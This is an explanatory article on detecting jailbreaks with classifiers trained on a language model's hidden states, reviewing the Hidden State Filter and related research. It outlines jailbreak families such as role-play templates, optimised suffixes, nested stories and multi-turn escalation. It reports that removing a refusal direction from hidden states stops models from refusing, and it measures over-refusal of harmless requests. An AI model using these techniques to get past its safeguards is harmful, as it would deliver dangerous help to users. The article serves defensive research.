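# Detecting jailbreaks with classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states

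## What does it mean to treat jailbreak defence as classification?

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation written to make a language model give help its developers trained it to refuse. One defence leaves the model unchanged and attaches a small classifier, called a probe. As the model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and the probe turns one or more of these lists into a score. If the score passes a set threshold, the system refuses the request or sends it for a closer check.

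### Safety training and jailbreaks

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, then train it further on conversations so that it replies as an assistant. This second stage includes safety training, in which the model learns from example replies and human ratings of its own replies to decline requests for things like weapon instructions or help with fraud. The learned tendency to refuse is imperfect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that chat models still comply with some plainly worded harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, a fault known as over-refusal.

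An attacker tries to produce the first error on purpose. As Xu, Hu and colleagues define it in *SoK* (2026), the attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a new prompt *T*(*P*). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that the model's reply fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares the reply with the original request because the transformed wording may no longer show what the attacker wanted. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks which obscure the request's wording had some success on all seven models it covers, which come from five developers and have 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were not reliably harder to jailbreak.

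A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks made by the same method. These six come up most often in work on probes:

- Role-play templates: the attacker pastes the request into a ready-made text that tells the model to play a character without restrictions.
- Optimised suffixes: a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a compliant answer more likely when it follows the request. The best-known method is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), and its suffixes are usually gibberish.
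- Rewriting: a second language model rephrases the request, often revising it after each refusal, as in the method PAIR.
- Nested scenarios: the request becomes a task inside a story, or inside a story within a story, as in DeepInception.
- In-context examples: the prompt opens with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern.
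- Multi-turn escalation: the conversation starts harmlessly and moves towards the target over several turns, as in Crescendo.

There is no agreed list of jailbreak types. Xu and colleagues count seven, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists a different seven. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey of guardrails also titled *SoK*, group translating a request into a rare language with splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, calling both "implicit" jailbreaks, while Xu and colleagues put them in separate families. A claim that a probe detects an unseen family therefore depends on how the families are defined.

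### One prompt through the model

The prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a program. Before the model receives it, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of control markers that show where the user's message starts and ends. The template often also adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still works by continuing a sequence, so without the opening marker it may continue the user's message instead of replying. Templates differ between models, even those that share the same base model.

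A tokeniser then cuts the wrapped text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the markers become tokens too. Suppose there are 20 in all. The model looks up a vector for each one, and this stack of 20 vectors passes through a series of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. An attention step gathers information from the current position and earlier ones and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward step then transforms what is there and adds its own result. For the token at position *t* and layer *l*:

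*h*(*t*, *l*) = *h*(*t*, *l* − 1) + attention(*t*, *l*) + feed-forward(*t*, *l*)

The vector *h*(*t*, *l*) is called the hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one as the first token of the reply, appends it to the input, and repeats the process.

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A short question of 20 tokens would produce 640 hidden states, one per token after each layer, or about 2.6 million numbers. Most probes use only one of those 640 vectors.

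Classifiers usually use the hidden state at the last token because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, "Python process" comes after "kill" and cannot affect the hidden state there, so a classifier using that state could not distinguish a question about software from one about murder. Only the hidden state at the last token can draw on the entire prompt, as well as earlier turns of the conversation if they are still in the model's input. Even so, it may not retain everything relevant.

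"Last token" can mean the last token of the user's message or the last token of the template that follows it. The model has read the whole request by either position, but Zhao and colleagues found that the two behave differently. When they removed the template tokens after the message, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 (Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model) refused fell from 96% to 58.9%. Much of the refusal seems to form at these template tokens.

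### The task and its measures

Write *h* for the chosen hidden state, a vector of *d* numbers. A probe is a function that maps *h* to a score *s*. A linear probe computes a weighted sum plus a constant:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. For hidden states of 4,096 entries, the whole probe is 4,097 numbers. Many probes then map *s* to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, so that it resembles a probability. The operator picks a threshold *τ*, and when *s* exceeds *τ*, the system can refuse, escalate the request to a slower and more careful checker, or just log it for later review. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the task to a single function that takes the vector and returns 0 (benign) or 1 (malicious). Keeping the score separate from the decision lets the operator move the threshold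 without retraining the probe.

Linear probes are older than chat models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted them to every layer of image-recognition networks to see how well each layer separated the image classes. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, and insisted that the measurement must never influence the network. In *HSF*, Qian and Sha (2024) used the same kind of measurement to block requests, with a plug-in called the Hidden State Filter. They described their approach as framing defence "as a classification problem".

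Once defence is classification, the standard measures of a classifier apply. Suppose a tester sends 100 jailbreaks, each carrying a harmful request, and 900 harmless requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the probe flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the probe flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. All three change with the threshold, and the share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare harmful requests are.

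AUC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with a high AUC can still have a badly chosen threshold.

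Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful help despite the defence. In the example, ten jailbreaks get past the probe. If the model refuses six of them and answers four, the attack success rate is 4%. The rate therefore reflects both the probe and the model's own safety training, so Wang, Ji and colleagues separately report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. In Qian and Sha's results, the in-context attack on Meta's Llama 2 chat model succeeded 0% of the time with no defence, so a filter that never flagged anything would also have had an attack success rate of 0%.

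The attack success rate also depends on the standard used to judge replies. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) counts a reply as a success only if the model does not refuse, produces harmful content, and gives detailed and accurate guidance on what the attacker asked for. Looser standards count more replies as successes. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) notes that no standard is universally adopted, and in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* the ranking of the seven models changed with how success was measured. This makes attack success rates from different papers hard to compare, and small differences between them mean little.

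### Three meanings of a label

A probe learns whatever its training labels mark. In this field the positive label can mean that the request is harmful, that the prompt is an attack, or that the attack will succeed, and papers use "malicious" or "jailbreak" loosely enough to cover any of these. Consider a request for help forging a medical prescription:

| Prompt | Harmful request? | Attack? | Succeeds? |
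|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request; the model refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Same request in a role-play template; the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same request in a second template; the model complies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bread recipe in the second template | No | Yes | No |

Makers of moderation tools take the case in the last row seriously. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) train a guard model of the same name, a separate language model that judges whether text is harmful. Its training data include both harmful and harmless requests rewritten with tactics from real jailbreaks. The prompt-only items include 11,289 harmful prompts in attack form and 11,411 harmless ones. In such data, the presence of an attack tactic is almost useless for predicting harm, so the classifier has to rely on other features of the prompt.

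Meta's Prompt Guard, a small text classifier, uses the second meaning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines the classifier's "direct jailbreak" class as techniques that explicitly try to override a model's safety conditioning or its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Under that definition, it is correct to flag the bread recipe in a role-play template and to pass the plain request for a forged prescription.

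The third and rarest meaning is predicting whether a jailbreak attempt will succeed. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) made 10,800 attempts with 35 methods and trained probes to predict which would work. Most attempts failed, and the median method's success rate ranged from 2% to 26% across five models. All the attempts started from harmful requests, so a harm label would mark nearly all of them positive, while the success label marks a small minority. Success also depends on the model as well as the prompt, so a probe that predicts it needs new labels for each new model. One role-play template worked more than 90% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, while the best method reached only 14% on the smallest Llama model in the study.

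Zhao and colleagues found a similar split inside the models. They extracted two directions from the hidden states: one at the end of the user's message that tracks harmfulness, and one at the end of the template that tracks refusal. They then took harmless instructions, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Shifting the hidden states along the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction left it at no. They also report that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. If that holds widely, a probe for harm could catch attacks that the model fails to refuse, which is the main reason to expect this defence to add anything.

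For a system that blocks requests, the harm label is the closest to what the operator wants, because it covers harmful requests, whether plain or disguised, and excludes harmless role-play. But people don't always agree on which prompts are harmful. When three people independently judged the prompts in WildGuard's test set, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some benchmarks use a broader label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) counts harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden system information, and prompt injections as malicious. Prompt injections are instructions planted in emails or documents that an AI agent reads.

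### Other defences, and what a probe requires

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) sorts detectors by whether they use the prompt's text, the model's internal signals or the model's output. Probes use internal signals. The simplest detector based on the prompt's text is a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a prompt's wording is to a language model and blocks prompts above a limit. It works mainly against gibberish suffixes. In Qian and Sha's tests on a Mistral model, such a filter cut the success rate of GCG from 80% to 0% but did not change the success rates of five other attacks, one of which was 98%. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that perplexity had an AUC of 0.52 on one well-known role-play template and 0.43 on another, but 0.96 on a different hand-written attack.

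Guard models such as WildGuard interpret text far better than simple text filters, and they work in front of any model, including one whose internals are secret, but they require running a second language model on each request. Output checks examine the reply, so they can judge the harm that actually appears instead of inferring it from the prompt. They add delay because they must wait for some or all of the reply. A probe reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation, and it can classify a prompt before the model generates the first word of its reply. The model still has to process the prompt, whereas a text filter placed in front can block it beforehand.

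The need for access to the model limits probes more than any other requirement. Fomin's threat model assumes that the defender can read the model's activations while it runs but cannot modify the model. Companies that run their own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight one, can read the activations, but customers who reach a closed model over the internet generally cannot. Safety fine-tuning, unlike a probe, changes the model's weights and may also change its answers to ordinary questions. With a probe, a request that scores below the threshold gets the same reply it would have got without one. However, a probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model, and Qian and Sha note that their filter needs retraining for every other model.

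## Do a model's hidden states separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests?

A probe can only work if harmful and harmless requests produce different hidden states. Researchers first looked for this difference in plots and later measured it with classifiers. They found it in almost every model they tried. It is less clear where the difference comes from, or whether it has to do with harm.

### The plots in the Hidden State Filter paper

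Most of these plots use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting each vector by its position along the first two directions reduces thousands of numbers to a point on a two-dimensional plot, while keeping as much of the variation as two directions can. PCA does not use labels, so the researcher colours the points as harmful or harmless afterwards.

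Qian and Sha made such plots before building their filter. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write a harmless version of each at about the same length. After manual checks, the harmful requests averaged 15.05 tokens and the harmless ones 17.14. They used three 7-billion-parameter chat models that they class as aligned, meaning trained to refuse harmful requests (Llama 2, Vicuna v1.5 and Mistral-instruct v0.2), and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a larger model without that training. For each request, they kept the last token's hidden state after the last layer.

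A straight line could separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones in the plots for the three aligned models, but not in the plot for the uncensored model. Qian and Sha concluded that aligned models distinguish the two kinds of request much better than unaligned ones. They give no error rates for the dividing lines, so this is a judgement by eye, and they compared only one unaligned model, which was about four times the size of the others.

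They then turned 50 of the harmful requests into jailbreaks and plotted Llama 2's hidden states for them. They used GCG's optimised suffixes, DeepInception's nested stories, the in-context attack and three other methods. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, GPTFuzz mutates hand-written templates, and ReNeLLM rewords a request and hides it inside another task. The jailbreaks were closer to the plain harmful requests than to the harmless ones. If that held generally, a probe could detect jailbreaks by their similarity to plain harmful requests.

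Llama 2 is an easy model for this test because it refuses most jailbreaks. In Qian and Sha's later tests, the six attacks succeeded 0% to 44% of the time on Llama 2 without a defence, compared with 56% to 98% on Mistral. Many of the plotted jailbreaks therefore probably failed, and jailbreaks that the model is about to refuse should lie near the plain requests it also refuses. The plots also include no harmless requests in the same disguises, so they cannot show how much of a jailbreak's position comes from the request and how much from the disguise.

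### The other studies from 2024

The plotting method came from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The paper asks whether safety prompts, which are standing instructions to refuse harmful requests, help a model recognise harm or just make it more likely to refuse. Zheng's team had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, that used the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused to answer, checked the rest by hand, and kept 100 questions of each kind. The average lengths were 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, a closer match than Qian and Sha's.

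In PCA plots for eight 7-billion-parameter chat models, harmful and harmless questions were largely separate even without a safety prompt. Adding one did not noticeably widen the gap, but it did change the models' behaviour. Mistral-instruct v0.1 complied with 65% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt and 20% with Llama 2's official one. The same prompt raised Llama 2's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. Safety prompts moved the hidden states of both kinds of question towards refusal, which fits the second explanation.

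Only two of the eight models, Llama 2 and Code Llama, had gone through heavy safety training. Without a safety prompt, four of the others complied with more than half of the harmful questions, yet their hidden states still separated. This weakens Qian and Sha's link between separation and alignment. Qian and Sha also list Mistral-instruct v0.2 as extensively safety-trained, while Zheng and colleagues do not. Qian and Sha's own results favour Zheng and colleagues' classification, since the undefended model gave harmful help on 77% of AdvBench requests.

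*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin et al., 2024) also plots hidden states. *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al.) cites it and the other two studies as having found a clear separation.

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how well classifiers could separate harmful questions from ordinary ones using hidden states. They took the harmful questions from AdvBench and two similar lists, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the ordinary ones. From these they drew 500 samples and held out 30% for testing. They covered five model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat version. After every layer, they trained two classifiers on the last token's hidden state: a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes,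 and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and passed 95% within a few more. It was about the same for base and chat models.

The classifiers also used hidden states from ten chat models to sort prompts into three classes: ordinary questions, plain harmful questions, and jailbreaks made with GCG, AutoDAN or DeepInception. Random guessing would score about 33%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the linear classifier scored 31% before the first layer, 85% after it and 99% after the sixth. By the sixth layer, both classifiers scored at least 97% on all ten models.

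The chat template ends every prompt with the same marker, so before the first layer the last token has the same vector for every prompt and no classifier could beat chance. Zhou's team nevertheless take the chance-level score there as evidence that their classifiers were not overfitting. Scores rise quickly afterwards, but after one layer the last position has gathered information from the other tokens only once. A classifier that already does well there is probably using vocabulary and format more than the meaning of the request. The prompts did differ in style, because language models wrote all the ordinary questions and the harmful ones came from existing benchmarks.

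### Newer evidence

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) covers a wider range of training histories. Three of its eight models are base models (GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), and three are instruction-tuned relatives of these, which their developers trained further to follow instructions. The seventh is an "abliterated" Llama 3.1, an instruction-tuned model with its safety behaviour removed. The eighth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which processes text without attention.

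Their features summarise the whole prompt instead of its last token. For each layer, they stack the hidden states of *N* prompts, each with *T* positions and *d* entries per position, into a block *X* of size *N* × *T* × *d*. They then approximate the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

*X* ≈ Σ *aᵣ* ∘ *bᵣ* ∘ *cᵣ*, for *r* = 1 to 20

Here ∘ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. The vectors *bᵣ* and *cᵣ* describe how pattern *r* is spread over positions and hidden-state entries, and *aᵣ* gives its strength in each prompt. This gives 20 numbers for each prompt, which a small classifier uses to label it as a jailbreak or benign.

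Kadali and Papalexakis plot the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are correct, for each layer. They describe it as consistently high in all eight models, starting from early layers. Their jailbreaks were mostly personas, role-play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules. They did not test optimised suffixes or PAIR's automated rewriting.

In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues compared what a model's hidden states contain with what the model does. They used Mistral 7B and WildJailbreak, a dataset of safe and unsafe instructions, about half of them in jailbreak form. A small neural network trained on the last token's final hidden state flagged 87% of the unsafe test prompts and classified 99% of a set of exam questions as safe. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, flagged 56% of the same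 unsafe prompts. Linear probes trained on each layer became accurate from about layer 15, roughly halfway through the model.

Mistral itself also identified 84% of the unsafe prompts when instructed to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. When it answered WildJailbreak prompts normally, it produced unsafe replies about half the time. The exam questions are an easy test of false positives, however, because they don't resemble attacks. The study doesn't report a separate false positive rate for harmless prompts in jailbreak form.

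### Does safety training create the separation?

Results from Qian and Sha's uncensored model suggest that it does. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They trained a support vector machine on last-layer hidden states, using harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval. They tested it on held-out prompts from both datasets and on AdvBench, which was not used in training. Every AdvBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy on it equals recall.

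| Model | Version | Accuracy, same datasets | Accuracy, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 99.2% | 33.1% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 99.6% | 46.7% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Base | 99.6% | 45.7% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 99.6% | 43.4% |

On familiar data the two versions are practically the same. If safety training created the separation, the base models should have scored much lower.

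Both results can be right. PCA finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most, whether or not those directions relate to the labels, while a trained classifier uses the labels to search for any direction that separates the classes. Suppose a hidden state had only three entries. The first two vary with topic and length, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the third is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show the first two entries, which have a variance of 100 each, and omit the third, which has a variance of 1. The groups would look mixed in the plot, but a linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would classify every request correctly.

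Safety training may enlarge an existing difference until it dominates the plot. The last layer's hidden state at the last token determines the first word of the reply. A model that refuses harmful requests is about to begin an apology to a harmful request and an answer to an ordinary one, which should push the two groups apart in the hidden state that Qian and Sha examined. An uncensored model begins an answer to both. A plot of the last token could also miss information about harm, since Zhao's team and *HARC* (2026), a paper on making safety training more robust, both take the harmfulness direction from a few tokens earlier, at the end of the user's message.

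Zhou and colleagues applied the model's final output step to hidden states from middle layers, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which words each state favoured. In the chat version of Llama 2, the states between layers 16 and 24 favoured positive words for ordinary requests and negative words for harmful ones. In the base version, both kinds of request led to the same sort of formatting words, even though the hidden states contained enough information to classify the requests.

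The choice of prompts also matters. Qian and Sha compared harmful requests with harmless versions of the same requests. Wang's team compared two datasets compiled by different people for different purposes, so a classifier could reach 99% by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The team's high scores for base models may therefore be weak evidence that hidden states separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

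The simplest test would be to train a probe on the uncensored model's hidden states with Qian and Sha's 200 requests, but nobody has done this. Qian and Sha ran their filter only on the three aligned models. The closest evidence comes from Kadali and Papalexakis's abliterated model, whose hidden states still separated jailbreaks from benign prompts after its safety behaviour was removed. That makes a limitation of the plot the more likely explanation, although an abliterated model has been through safety training and may keep traces of it.

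In a later version of the workshop paper, Chrabąszcz and colleagues tracked how the separation develops by training a detector on saved copies of OLMo2-7B from different stages of its training. The detector measures how far a prompt's hidden states lie from typical safe and unsafe examples at several layers. Its average F1 score rose from 54% after 1 billion training tokens to 72% after 40 billion, but gained only 6 more points by 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on example conversations then added about 10 points. Most of the separation thus appeared early, before the model was trained as an assistant.

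The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning also helps a probe with unfamiliar data. Chrabąszcz's team compared four pairs of models and found that probe performance consistently dropped less on new datasets for the instruction-tuned version. Wang and colleagues write that tuned models did marginally better on unseen data, but in their figures only Gemma did, and the other two did slightly worse. Chrabąszcz's team trained on a large and varied moderation dataset and averaged over several benchmarks, while Wang's team trained on at most 500 prompts from each of two sources and tested on one list of harmful requests. The first design is the better test of transfer, so a modest benefit from tuning seems more likely than none.

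### Does the model use the information?

High probe accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the label from the hidden state, but not that the model's later layers do the same. A hidden state contains a lot of information about the prompt, including its language and approximate length, and much of it may not affect whether the model refuses. For example, Mistral gave unsafe answers to half of the unsafe prompts in WildJailbreak, even though its hidden states distinguished most of them.

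To test for use, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether behaviour changes. The usual method starts with a difference of means:

*v* = (mean hidden state of harmful requests) − (mean hidden state of harmless requests)

*HARC* reports that Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction at a token after the user's message. Removing it from the hidden states stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When Zhao and colleagues added their harmfulness direction to Llama 3's hidden states, the model refused up to 94% of harmless instructions, close to the 100% they reached with the refusal direction. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction.

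Zhou's team replaced the last token's entire hidden state in one middle layer with an average taken from five ordinary requests, only for the first word of the reply. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 79% in the smaller Vicuna model and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama 3, but only from 0% to 1.7% in the smaller Llama 2. Something in that hidden state clearly matters for refusal in the first two models, but replacing all of it can't show whether information about harm is responsible.

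These experiments suggest that models use some of the differences in hidden states that separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests, but they do not show that any particular probe detects the differences the model uses. When many entries of a hidden state are correlated with the label, a probe can learn a combination of them that classifies well but that the model does not use.

Kadali and Papalexakis state that high separability at a layer does not mean the layer causes jailbreaks. Skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal in the abliterated Llama model stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got normal answers. However, the method skips a layer only when the classifier puts the probability of a jailbreak there above 0.7, so it may have skipped few or no layers for most benign prompts. Jailbreaks that got truncated or incoherent replies also counted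 as stopped. Without a comparison that skips other layers for the same prompts, the result mostly confirms that the classifier could pick out jailbreaks.

### Is the separating feature harm?

A classifier can use any feature that differs between its sets of training examples. Besides being harmful, the jailbreaks in these studies are often longer than the ordinary requests, contain role-play instructions or gibberish, and come from different people or programs. Zhou's three-way classifier and Kadali and Papalexakis's classifier could both succeed by recognising the text that a jailbreak adds around a harmful request. The "harmfulness direction" in *HARC* comes from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so it may also include differences in style.

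Zheng's matched questions give the best-controlled plot, because the harmful and harmless ones share a verb, a format and a length. Their vocabulary still differs: one question in the pair above contains "crime" and "evidence", and the other contains "recyclable materials". A list of suspicious words would separate many such pairs.

Wang and colleagues plotted harmful prompts together with harmless rewrites that kept the grammar but changed the dangerous words, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. In PCA plots for three instruction-tuned models, the rewrites clustered with the harmful originals, while prompts from other datasets formed their own clusters. Qian and Sha's harmless requests were also rewrites of AdvBench prompts, but they separated from the harmful ones. The results probably differ because PCA's axes depend on which prompts are in the plot. When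 the plot contains only harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, the difference between those two groups can be the largest. Once prompts from other datasets are added, differences in format and source can determine the first two axes, and the same pairs then appear close together.

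## How is a plug-in classifier built and run?

The Hidden State Filter from Qian and Sha is a probe on a model's last layer. Building it means choosing which hidden states to read, joining them into one list of numbers, fitting a weight to each number using labelled requests, and setting a threshold.

### From hidden states to a decision

The filter uses the last layer's hidden states for the last *k* tokens. Qian and Sha tried every *k* from 1 to 8, stopping there because the shortest prompt has eight tokens, including Llama 2's chat template. The last four tokens belong to the template and are the same for every prompt, so with *k* at 4 or below the filter uses only template positions. A larger *k* also includes the end of the user's message. The hidden states at the template positions still differ between prompts because attention carries information there from the request.

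Call the last token's hidden state *h*₁, the one before it *h*₂, and so on back to *h*ₖ. The filter joins them in reading order and puts a vector of zeros between neighbours:

*x* = [*h*ₖ, **0**, …, **0**, *h*₂, **0**, *h*₁]

It then scores *x* as any linear probe would and applies the logistic function:

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

If *p* is above 0.5, the system stops and returns a refusal. Otherwise the model answers as usual. Since *p* equals 0.5 exactly when *s* is 0, this is the same as checking whether the weighted sum is positive.

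A toy version with *k* = 2 and hidden states of two entries shows the whole calculation. Suppose a harmful request produces these states:

*h*₂ = (0.5, −1.0) and *h*₁ = (2.0, 1.0)

With the zeros in between, the input is:

*x* = (0.5, −1.0, 0, 0, 2.0, 1.0)

Suppose training has produced the weights *w* = (1.0, 0.5, 3.0, −2.0, 0.8, 0.4) and the constant *b* = −0.6. Then:

*s* = 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.4

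*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) ≈ 0.80

The score is above 0.5, so the filter blocks the request. A harmless request with *h*₂ = (0.2, 0.4) and *h*₁ = (−1.0, 0.5) gives *s* = 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 and *p* ≈ 0.31, so the filter lets it through.

The third and fourth weights, 3.0 and −2.0, didn't affect either score because they multiply zeros. Qian and Sha add this padding to mark where one token ends and the next begins, and expect it to help the classifier. It can't help in a weighted sum, since removing the zeros would leave every score unchanged. The markers are also unnecessary because each entry has its own weight, and its position in the list already identifies its token.

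The filter may not be a single weighted sum. Qian and Sha call it a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that normally has at least one layer between input and output, but the formula they print is ordinary logistic regression. The padding is useless either way, because a multilayer perceptron also starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs.

The real filter does the same arithmetic on longer vectors. Llama 2's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and the main results for that model use *k* = 7, so the filter has 7 × 4,096 = 28,672 informative inputs. The six blocks of padding add 24,576 zeros, for a total length of 53,248.

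### Fitting the weights

Qian and Sha trained their filter on 12,000 requests, half of them harmful. The harmful requests came equally from UltraSafety and the prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets made for safety training. The harmless ones came from databricks-dolly-15k, a collection of ordinary instructions. Each request goes through the language model once, and the software saves the last *k* hidden states. The filter is then trained on these saved states without running the language model again.

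The label *l* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, so this probe uses the harm label and not the success label. Training looks for weights that make the binary cross-entropy loss small:

*L* = −*l* ln(*p*) − (1 − *l*) ln(1 − *p*)

Only one of the two terms counts for any given request. In the toy example, the harmful request scored 0.80, so its loss is −ln(0.80) ≈ 0.22. If the label had been "harmless", the same score would have given a loss of −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.6. Confident mistakes therefore produce a much larger loss than hesitant correct answers.

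After computing the loss, the training program shifts each weight in the direction that reduces it. For a weighted sum with a logistic score, the slope of the loss along weight *i* is (*p* − *l*) × *xᵢ*. The harmless toy request scored 0.31 instead of 0, so *p* − *l* is 0.31. The first entry of *h*₁ is −1.0, so with a step size of 0.1, its weight rises from 0.8 to 0.831. The other weights and the constant shift by the same rule, and the request's score falls from 0.31 to 0.29. The weights on the padding have a slope of zero, so they keep their starting values. Training repeats these steps over the whole dataset and uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the classifier at each step so that it can't depend too heavily on a few of them.

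When *k* is 3 or more, the filter has at least 12,288 weights, which is more than the number of requests in the training set for Llama 2. A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can usually fit its training data perfectly in many different ways. Dropout favours some of these solutions but doesn't reduce them to one.

Qian and Sha describe a training set for Llama 2 that contains only plain requests. Mistral had weaker safety training, so for that model they sampled another 750 requests from both the harmful and the harmless set and put them into jailbreak templates. Their appendix compares versions of the Vicuna filter with and without templates, and the main Vicuna results match the version with templates.

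Adding the templates greatly reduced the success rates of some attacks. For Vicuna, ReNeLLM's success rate fell from 68% to 7%. For Mistral, the rate for DeepInception's nested stories fell from 93% to 0%, while the rate for GCG's optimised suffixes rose from 0% to 4%. Qian and Sha say they used "template completion" templates, and in their own survey of attacks they place DeepInception, ReNeLLM and the in-context attack in that category. The Mistral and Vicuna filters may therefore have been trained on the same attack families they were later tested on.

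For Llama 2, by contrast, all six jailbreak families in the tests should have been new to the filter. If so, the Llama 2 results show how well a filter trained on plain harmful requests detects disguised ones. But the training data may have included jailbreak prompts. It came from UltraSafety, which Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Controllable Preference Optimization* as 3,000 harmful instructions, each paired with a jailbreak prompt. Qian and Sha took 3,000 samples from it and call them queries. This probably means they used the instructions alone, but they do not say so.

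UltraSafety also overlaps with the test data. Guo and colleagues took 1,000 seed instructions from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, the two lists of plain harmful requests on which Qian and Sha test their filter. A low attack success rate on those lists may partly reflect requests that the filter saw in training. *SafeInt* (2025), which presents a defence that alters hidden states instead of classifying them, uses AdvBench for both training and testing, but draws separate requests for each and states that the two sets do not overlap.

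### What happens when a request arrives

Qian and Sha describe the filter as working before inference, meaning before the model generates a reply. The prompt must still pass through every layer, because the filter reads the last one. If the filter blocks the request, the operator saves the computation needed to generate a reply. Otherwise, generation continues from hidden states already in memory.

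The filter adds very little computation. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, or about 140 billion for a 20-token prompt. The filter performs 28,672 for the whole prompt, about one five-millionth as many.

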